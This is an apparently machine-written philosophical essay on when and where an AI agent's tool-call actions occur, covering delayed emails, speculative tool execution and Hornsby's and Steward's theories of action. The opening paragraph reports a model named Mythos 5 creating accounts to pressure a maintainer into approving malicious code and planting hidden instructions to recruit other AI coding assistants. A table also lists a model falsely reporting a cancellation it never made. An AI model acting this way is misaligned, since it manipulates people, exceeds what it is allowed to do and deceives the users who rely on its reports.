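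Mythos 5's behaviour in July is better evidence of an aim than any re-sent call. The malicious code needed the maintainer's approval, so the model created accounts to press for it. It also planted hidden instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. These steps have little in common as text, but they were meant to bring about the same result. Training may have produced this behaviour too, but "a trained pattern" describes it poorly unless the pattern includes pursuing a goal by whatever means are available.

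An aim that spans several calls also affects how many tryings there are. Ruben imagines a man who can stop a flood only by starting a pump, lowering a barrier and closing a sluice. The man performs three actions but tries only once, so the trying can't be identical with any one of them. Ruben uses this against views like Cleveland's. Mythos 5's steps fit the example fairly well. Three attempts to send a valid cancel_event call fit it less well, because each call was meant to be enough by itself, and it is natural to say the assistant tried three times.

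McGinn points out that people mostly try to achieve ends and give little thought to the means. A footballer, for example, tries to score and doesn't think about his leg. If the assistant has an aim that persists through the rejected calls, it was trying to cancel the meeting all along, and the three attempts were part of that one effort. If it has only learned to repair calls, it made three attempts at a call, and only the user was trying to cancel the meeting.

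### The cases side by side

The middle columns show what each view of where the agent acts implies. The last column assumes that the model has aims of some kind.

| Case | Decision | Emission | Parsing | Execution | Whole stretch | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in prose where a call was needed | no act, unless it had settled on a call | no act | no act | no act | not begun | nothing, or a decision |
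| Writes the opening marker and halts | acted, if it had settled on a tool | not yet | not yet | not yet | begun | the start of an attempt, at nothing definite |
| Garbles the call | acted | unclear | not yet | not yet | begun | an attempt to call the tool |
| Calls a tool that doesn't exist | acted | acted | acted, unless parsing includes the schema check | not yet | begun | an attempt that could not succeed |
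| Leaves out event_id | acted, if it had picked a meeting | acted | acted, unless parsing includes the schema check | not yet | begun | an attempt to cancel this meeting, or just some meeting |
| A person refuses approval | acted | acted | acted | not yet | begun | an attempt, or a request for permission |
| The calendar service is down | acted | acted | acted | unclear | begun | an act that failed to achieve its aim |
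| The meeting is cancelled but the result is lost | acted | acted | acted | acted | finished, if the stretch ends at the effect | a cancellation the model can't confirm |
| Claims a cancellation without making a call | no sign of an act | no act | no act | no act | not begun | a false report |
| A simulator answers the call | acted | acted | acted | no act | begun | an attempt, if the model took the tool to be real |

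## When and where the act occurs

An agent can write a tool call in the morning that sends an email in the afternoon, after the agent has stopped running. Philosophers have argued about such delays since 1971, when Judith Jarvis Thomson asked when a killing takes place if the victim dies some time after the shooting. They also disagree about where an action takes place, and some have located it inside the person's body. Both debates concern people, but they apply quite directly to the scheduled email.

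### An email written at nine and sent at five

Suppose that on a Tuesday a user asks an assistant to send Dana a contract at 5 pm. At 09:00 the assistant writes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "input": { "to": "Dana", "attachment": "contract.pdf", "send_at": "17:00" }
}
```

The harness runs the function immediately. A mail server queues the message and returns "scheduled", and the assistant tells the user that the email will go out at 17:00. The session ends at 09:05, so the network does no more work on this conversation. The mail server sends the message at 17:00. When did the assistant send the email?

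Deciding on, writing and parsing the tool call all happen at about 09:00. If the act occurs at execution, its time is unclear, because the function runs at 09:00 but only schedules another program to send the message at 17:00. The process takes eight hours from decision to sending, and the agent isn't running for most of that time.

Thomson's puzzle has the same form. Smith shoots Jones on Saturday, and Jones dies of the wound on Sunday. If Smith killed Jones on Saturday, then Jones was still alive that evening, after Smith had killed him. But if Smith killed him on Sunday, he did it on a day when he may have done nothing.

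### One act or several

Anscombe shared Davidson's view that one act can have many descriptions. She compared treating each description as a separate act to treating the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* as two men, when Dickens wrote both. On this view, writing the call, scheduling the email and sending the email are the same act, which took place at 09:00. This fits with the assistant having nothing more to do after that.

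The cost becomes clear at noon. If the user asks whether the email has gone, the right answer is no, yet on this view the act of sending it is already over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logical version of the problem, which for the email would run like this:

1. The writing of the call happened before the sending of the email.
2. The writing of the call is the sending of the email.
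3. So the writing of the call happened before the writing of the call.

Defenders can reply that replacing one name for an act with another in a sentence containing "before" can change whether the sentence is true. They can also say that such sentences are true but misleading. "He married his widow" sounds wrong, but it is true if the woman he married later became his widow.

Goldman, who counts a separate act for each property, avoids the problem by rejecting the second step. But he can't place the writing in the morning and the sending in the afternoon, because under his theory neither act can come after the other.

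His theory also implies that there are many acts. If the assistant sent the email, sent it to Dana and sent it with an attachment, it performed three acts of sending, although Dana received one message. The theory even rules out the seemingly harmless inference from "the sending happened on Tuesday" to "the sending and the sending on Tuesday were the same act".

### An act that changes after it is over

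Bennett (1973), in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, argues that there is a single act, but that it can acquire new characteristics later. In his example, A shoots B in a duel at dawn, and B dies at dusk. A performed one action, which was a shooting at dawn and became a killing at dusk.

Bennett argues that an act can gain a new description after it is over, just as a man can become notorious after his death because notoriety depends on what other people think of him. For example, a birth in 1813 could not be described as the birth of the composer of *Parsifal* until about 1880. Similarly, an act that causes a later death becomes a killing only when the victim dies.

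In the logical notation that Bennett borrows from Davidson, the email case would look like this:

∃x (x was by the assistant & x occurred at 09:00 & x became a sending at 17:00)

This sensibly implies that at noon the assistant has acted, but its act doesn't yet count as sending the message. If the user deletes the message from the queue at two o'clock, the act never counts as sending it.

Bennett finds support in the law. If A shoots B, prosecutors may charge A with assault and change the charge to homicide when B dies. John Hinckley shot James Brady in 1981, and when Brady died of the wound 33 years later, a medical examiner ruled the death a homicide.

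Mossel objects that Bennett only postpones the puzzle. After 17:00, the 09:00 act is a sending, so the assistant seems to have sent the email at 09:00 after all. Bennett partly accepts this, saying that "at dawn" can be the correct answer if the questioner knows that there was a killing and wants to know when the killer acted. Likewise, "09:00" could be the correct answer for someone reading the log on Wednesday, as long as they don't conclude that Dana had the contract by lunchtime.

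Bennett also observes that the sooner and more certainly B's death will follow, the more willing people are to say that A is killing B while A is still shooting. This explains why most tool calls don't raise the question of when the act occurs. When cancel_event deletes a meeting within a second, nobody needs separate times for the call and the cancellation.

### Acting after the session has ended

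Another answer is that the act lasts from 09:00 until 17:00. *Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* (Levy 2020) calls the corresponding view of killing "Thomsonian". An advantage of this view is that nobody counts as killed before they die. But it faces what philosophers call the problem of the acting dead: if the queen poisons the king and then dies before he does, she is still killing him after her own death.

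Unlike a dead person, the model behind our assistant may still be active at noon, answering thousands of other users. But none of those conversations concerns Dana's contract, so they don't make it more plausible that the assistant is sending it then. The same problem arises with ordinary calls. The network is idle while cancel_event runs, so if the act includes the execution, the agent acts while idle, though for a fraction of a second instead of eight hours.

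Levy thinks both sides are wrong to look for a single event with a single end. He treats the killing as a process, which can be under way before it is complete and may never be completed. A man who puts a cake in the oven is baking it before it is baked, and the baking continues after he has done his part. Likewise, the queen was killing the king before he died, first while she acted and then while the poison worked without her.

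On this account, the sending of the email lasted from 09:00 to 17:00, but the assistant's own action was only the first part of that process. The whole-stretch view would therefore be right about how long the sending lasted, but not about how long the assistant's act lasted.

Levy identifies the active phase by asking whether the agent controls what is happening, makes an effort, and can be asked why they are doing it. These markers don't determine exactly when the phase ends. It more plausibly ended when the assistant finished writing the call than at 09:05, even if the assistant also had a tool for recalling scheduled messages and so arguably controlled the email until then. Similarly, a queen who could still give the king an antidote isn't still poisoning him.

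Levy's solution requires two categories of things that happen, processes and events. He considers using only events, with a single event having an active and an inactive phase. But if actions are events, the active phase is itself an event of killing that ends before the king dies, so Davidson's problem returns.

In *When Did the Killing Occur?*, Sandis (2006) argues instead that killings do have a time and place, but that we can't state them as precisely as we can for shootings. By that standard, "on Tuesday" is a good answer about the email, while "at 09:00" and "at 17:00" are both too precise. On a related view, the answer is vague because several events fit the meaning of "send" and that meaning doesn't determine which one is the sending.

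Sometimes people need a more precise answer. Suppose the company bans emails to Dana's firm from noon on Tuesday. People can agree on what happened at 09:00 and at 17:00 and still disagree about whether the assistant broke the rule. It seems better to ask what the rule was for than to look for a more exact time of sending. If the company wanted to keep documents from leaving, it should have emptied the queue at noon. If it wanted to regulate what its assistants do, this assistant had already finished acting when the ban began.

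### Tools that run before the call is complete

Some systems reverse the order and start the tool before the model has finished writing, so that users wait less. *Conveyor* (2024) called this technique "tool partial execution". In *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (2026), the software starts tasks as soon as the model has finished listing them, while the model is still writing the rest of its output.

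*Executing as You Generate* (Sun, Lin et al., 2026) applies the idea to models that write Python programs. Its system, EAGER, runs each statement as soon as it is complete. This is possible because a model, unlike a human programmer, doesn't go back and change what it has written. In tests that replayed finished programs at fixed speeds, an average of 89.8% of the running time overlapped with the writing. With live models, EAGER cut the total wait by up to 37.3% when the program ran without errors.

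EAGER can also interrupt the model when a statement fails, in which case part of the program has run even though the model never finished writing it. Someone who thinks the agent acts by writing then has to decide whether one act is writing a statement or writing the whole program. They don't have to decide this for an email, because EAGER waits for the complete program if any statement would change files or use the network.

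Other systems start a tool before the model has written any part of the call. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, use the model to predict its own next call:

1. The model starts to write its reasoning. After its first token, the controlling software starts a second run of the same model on the same prompt, but adds the marker that opens a call. The second run therefore writes a call immediately.
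2. The software checks how confident the second run is about the tool's name. If the least certain token in the name has a probability of at least 0.90, it runs the tool. Otherwise it may try again later in the reasoning.
3. When the original run finally writes its call, the software compares the two. If the name and arguments match exactly, it uses the stored result. If not, it runs the tool that the original run asked for.

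For Qwen3-32B, the first guess named the right tool in 74.6% to 99.6% of cases across benchmarks. The arguments were much harder to predict. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches, the guess had exactly the right arguments in 7.6% of cases at the start of the reasoning, 61.0% after four-fifths of it, and 97.5% at the end. With all its features on, SPORK reduced the median time per question from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds and the 95th-percentile time from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds.

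These figures don't show that the model has decided to call a tool by its first token, because the added marker forces the second run to call one. The second run's guess is only about which tool the model would use. In 11 test cases where the original run had called no tool, the second run still wrote calls, and Bai and colleagues judged nine of them correct.

When a guess about the call is right, the search may finish before the model writes the call. This is a difficulty for the emission view. On Davidson's approach, writing the call can be described as "searching the web" because it causes a search, but in this case the search has already happened.

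It is better to say that the written call obtained the result than to treat the second run's text as the real call. The software opened the call in the second run, and if that text counted as the real call, a wrong guess would mean that the assistant had made a search it never requested. Similarly, a barista may guess a regular customer's order and start making her usual coffee when she walks in, but the customer orders it only when she speaks.

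*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets guessed tool calls change files, but only in a private copy of the workspace. A smaller model guesses what a coding agent will do next, and the system runs the guess. The changes stay hidden until the agent itself writes the same call. The system then checks that the call matches, that the files it read are still current, that the recorded output is sound, and that the changes can still be applied. The system made the agent 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three benchmarks, and an audit of 4,010 checks found no wrongly accepted results.

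The system accepted only about 42% of its guessed tool calls in a separate test. If the agent acted whenever a tool ran, it would also have acted through the rejected guesses, although it never wrote those calls and their changes never reached the real workspace. Early execution is therefore a bigger problem for the execution view than for the emission view. When a guess is accepted, the agent's writing causes the changes to take effect even though the tool has already run, much as a manager sends a letter by signing one that a secretary has already typed.

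The only tools SPORK runs early are those that read information, and TomasuLLM never runs a call with irreversible effects early, so neither system shows how to describe an email sent before the model asks for it.

### Starting before the user has finished speaking

A voice assistant can start even earlier. In an example that Hu and Wang (2026), in *RASSG*, use, a user asks for a booking at 3 pm and then changes it to 4 pm in the same sentence. If the assistant has already started the 3 pm booking, it has to cancel it in time. Hu and Wang call the moment when a tool's effects become irreversible the "action boundary", and calculate it like this:

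b = min{ c + w, max(c, s + ℓ) }

Here c is when the current version of the request started, w is how long the tool allows for cancelling it, s is when the work began, and ℓ is how long the work takes. The boundary b is the end of the cancellation period or the end of the work, whichever comes first.

RASSG starts the tool once three speech-recognition results in a row give the same details. It then estimates the risk that the user will change them, and can cancel just before the boundary. Hu and Wang tested it on synthetic speech with simulated tools, using requests in which the speaker made a correction:

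| Method | Outdated request took effect | Average delay when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the user has finished | 0.58% | 8.7 s |
| Start on the first guess, cancel if it changes | 50.00% | 3.5 s |
| RASSG | 3.15% | 3.7 s |

In more than half of RASSG's runs on two public speech datasets, an outdated or wrong request still took effect, largely because the software misinterpreted the final request.

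The point of no return is a reasonable place to draw a line for preventing mistakes, but it is less plausible as the time of the agent's act. For Dana's email, both c and s are 09:00 and both w and ℓ are eight hours, so b is 17:00, which would put the action boundary almost eight hours after the agent stopped running. The boundary marks when other people lose the chance to stop the email, which can be long after the agent has done its part.

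### Inside the agent, or where the agent is

Where the act occurs is also complicated, since the network may run in a data centre, the harness on the user's laptop and the mail server in another country. Hornsby argued in her early book *Actions* (1980) that all actions occur inside the body. Steward explains the argument and rejects its conclusion in *Do Actions Occur Inside the Body?* (2001).

Hornsby starts from verbs that work with or without an object. If Alf moved the plate, the plate moved. "The movement of Alf's arm" can therefore mean either Alf's moving his arm or the arm's moving. Hornsby writes "movementT" for the first, because the verb is transitive, and "movementI" for the second. An action must be a movementT, since "his arm went up" isn't an answer to the question "What did he do?"

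The argument then goes as follows:

1. Someone who moves an arm causes it to move.
2. So a movementT is an event that causes a movementI.
3. The events that cause a body to move occur inside it.
4. So movementsT, and the actions that consist of them, occur inside the body.

Descriptions of software contain the same ambiguity. "The running of the function" can mean that the harness runs the function or that the function runs, and "emission" is ambiguous in the same way. If "emission" means the model's producing the text, Hornsby's reasoning puts the act inside the network. The decision view also puts it there, but Hornsby's reasoning doesn't rely on any claim about decisions.

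Applying the same reasoning directly to the email would place the act inside the mail server, where the immediate causes of the email's departure are. Hornsby avoids such results by first accepting, with Anscombe and Davidson, that an action with distant effects is the same action as the bodily movement that produces them.

Steward objects to the second step. She says an action is the causing of a movement, not one of the movement's causes. When a washing machine spins clothes, switches clicking and circuits closing inside it help cause the spinning. But the whole machine spins the clothes, and anyone can watch it do so. In the same way, a person's causing an arm to rise takes place where the person is, not at some point inside them.

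She also points out that we seem to see people raise their arms, which would be impossible if the raising were hidden inside them. Hornsby later gave the same reason for seeing her earlier conclusion as a problem. It would be similarly strange if only researchers with access to a network's activations could observe an AI agent doing something.

On Steward's view, the internal state that predicts a tool call is one of the causes of the call, while the act is the agent's causing the text to appear. That act takes place wherever the agent is, which is the data centre if the agent is the model alone, or the data centre and the laptop together if the agent includes the harness. The data centre may even change during a conversation, because each request contains the whole history, so a different machine can answer it. We therefore can't use Steward's account to find the agent's boundary, because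 we need to know the boundary before we can apply the account.

Steward's account rules out one defense of the whole-stretch view, the claim by some philosophers that causing something includes the effect as a part. She replies that if Peter raises his arm to attract the teacher's attention, raising his arm and attracting her attention would be two acts, because only the second includes the teacher's noticing. Every further effect would add another act. In the email example, sending the contract, informing Dana and closing the deal would be separate acts of different lengths.

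In another of Hornsby's arguments, an experimenter asks someone to contract a certain muscle, and they do it by clenching a fist. The muscle contracts before the fist closes, so if the clenching causes the contraction, the clenching must begin inside the body. Similarly, a researcher could ask a model to activate its internal direction for tool calls. The model could do so by writing a call, though the direction would become active before the first token appeared.

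Steward answers that a causing can continue after its effect has occurred. A golfer's stroke doesn't end when the club hits the ball, and a good follow-through is part of hitting it well. Contracting the muscle and clenching the fist are one action, which ends when the fist is closed.

The comparison with a golfer's swing also applies to EAGER. If the first line of a program takes effect while the model is still writing the last, the model's act can include all of the writing. The comparison doesn't extend to SPORK, because the tool may have finished before the model starts to write its call, whereas a golf ball can't be hit before the swing begins.

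### What a log can settle

Steward also discusses an argument from a 1993 paper by Hornsby, which she considers very powerful. Peter switches on a kettle. Neurons fire, his muscles contract, his finger moves, the switch goes on and the element heats up. We can describe this series of events without mentioning Peter. Hornsby asks how much of the series is his action.

There seems to be no definite answer to where an action begins and ends, and more research wouldn't supply one. Even if neuroscientists found the first brain event that belonged to the action, they couldn't discover by experiment where the action stopped and its effects began. Hornsby concludes that actions can't be picked out from this "impersonal" point of view. Identifying one requires the idea of a person who wants and intends things.

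A log of Dana's email presents a similar series:

```
09:00:00  model starts the call
09:00:01  model finishes the call
09:00:01  schema check passes
09:00:02  mail server returns "scheduled"
09:05:00  session ends
17:00:00  mail server sends the message
17:00:03  Dana's server accepts it
```

Engineers can't tell from these lines which ones make up the act of sending. Adding every layer's activations and a probe's readings would only give engineers more lines to choose from.

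Unlike the kettle case, a tool call has clearly marked boundaries. Nothing in Peter's nerves and muscles corresponds to the token that ends a call or to the labels "assistant" and "tool result". But engineers chose these markers so that programs could exchange data, and different companies choose differently. Anyone who uses the markers to decide where an act begins and ends is relying on those choices.

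We can also be sure of some facts about where an act occurs without knowing its exact boundary. Steward notes that a wedding can clearly take place inside a church even if nobody can say whether the guests' behaviour is part of it. Similarly, we can be sure that Dana's server performed no part of the assistant's act when it accepted the message, even if it is unclear whether the act began with the first token of the call or slightly earlier.

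So inspecting a log alone can't locate the boundary, but it can give exact answers to more specific questions. The assistant finished writing at 09:00:01. It had its last chance to change anything by 09:05, and the user could have stopped the email until 17:00. These times are more useful than a time for "the act" for most purposes, such as fixing a fault or deciding who should have intervened.

Hornsby's stronger conclusion, that actions are invisible from the impersonal point of view, is harder to apply to an AI agent. With Peter, we already know there is someone whose action the list of events leaves out. If the assistant has no wants or intentions, the log may leave nothing out, and on Hornsby's view there would be no action to find. If it has them, evidence of them is more likely to be in the user's request, the assistant's reasoning and its response when something goes wrong than in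 the timestamps.
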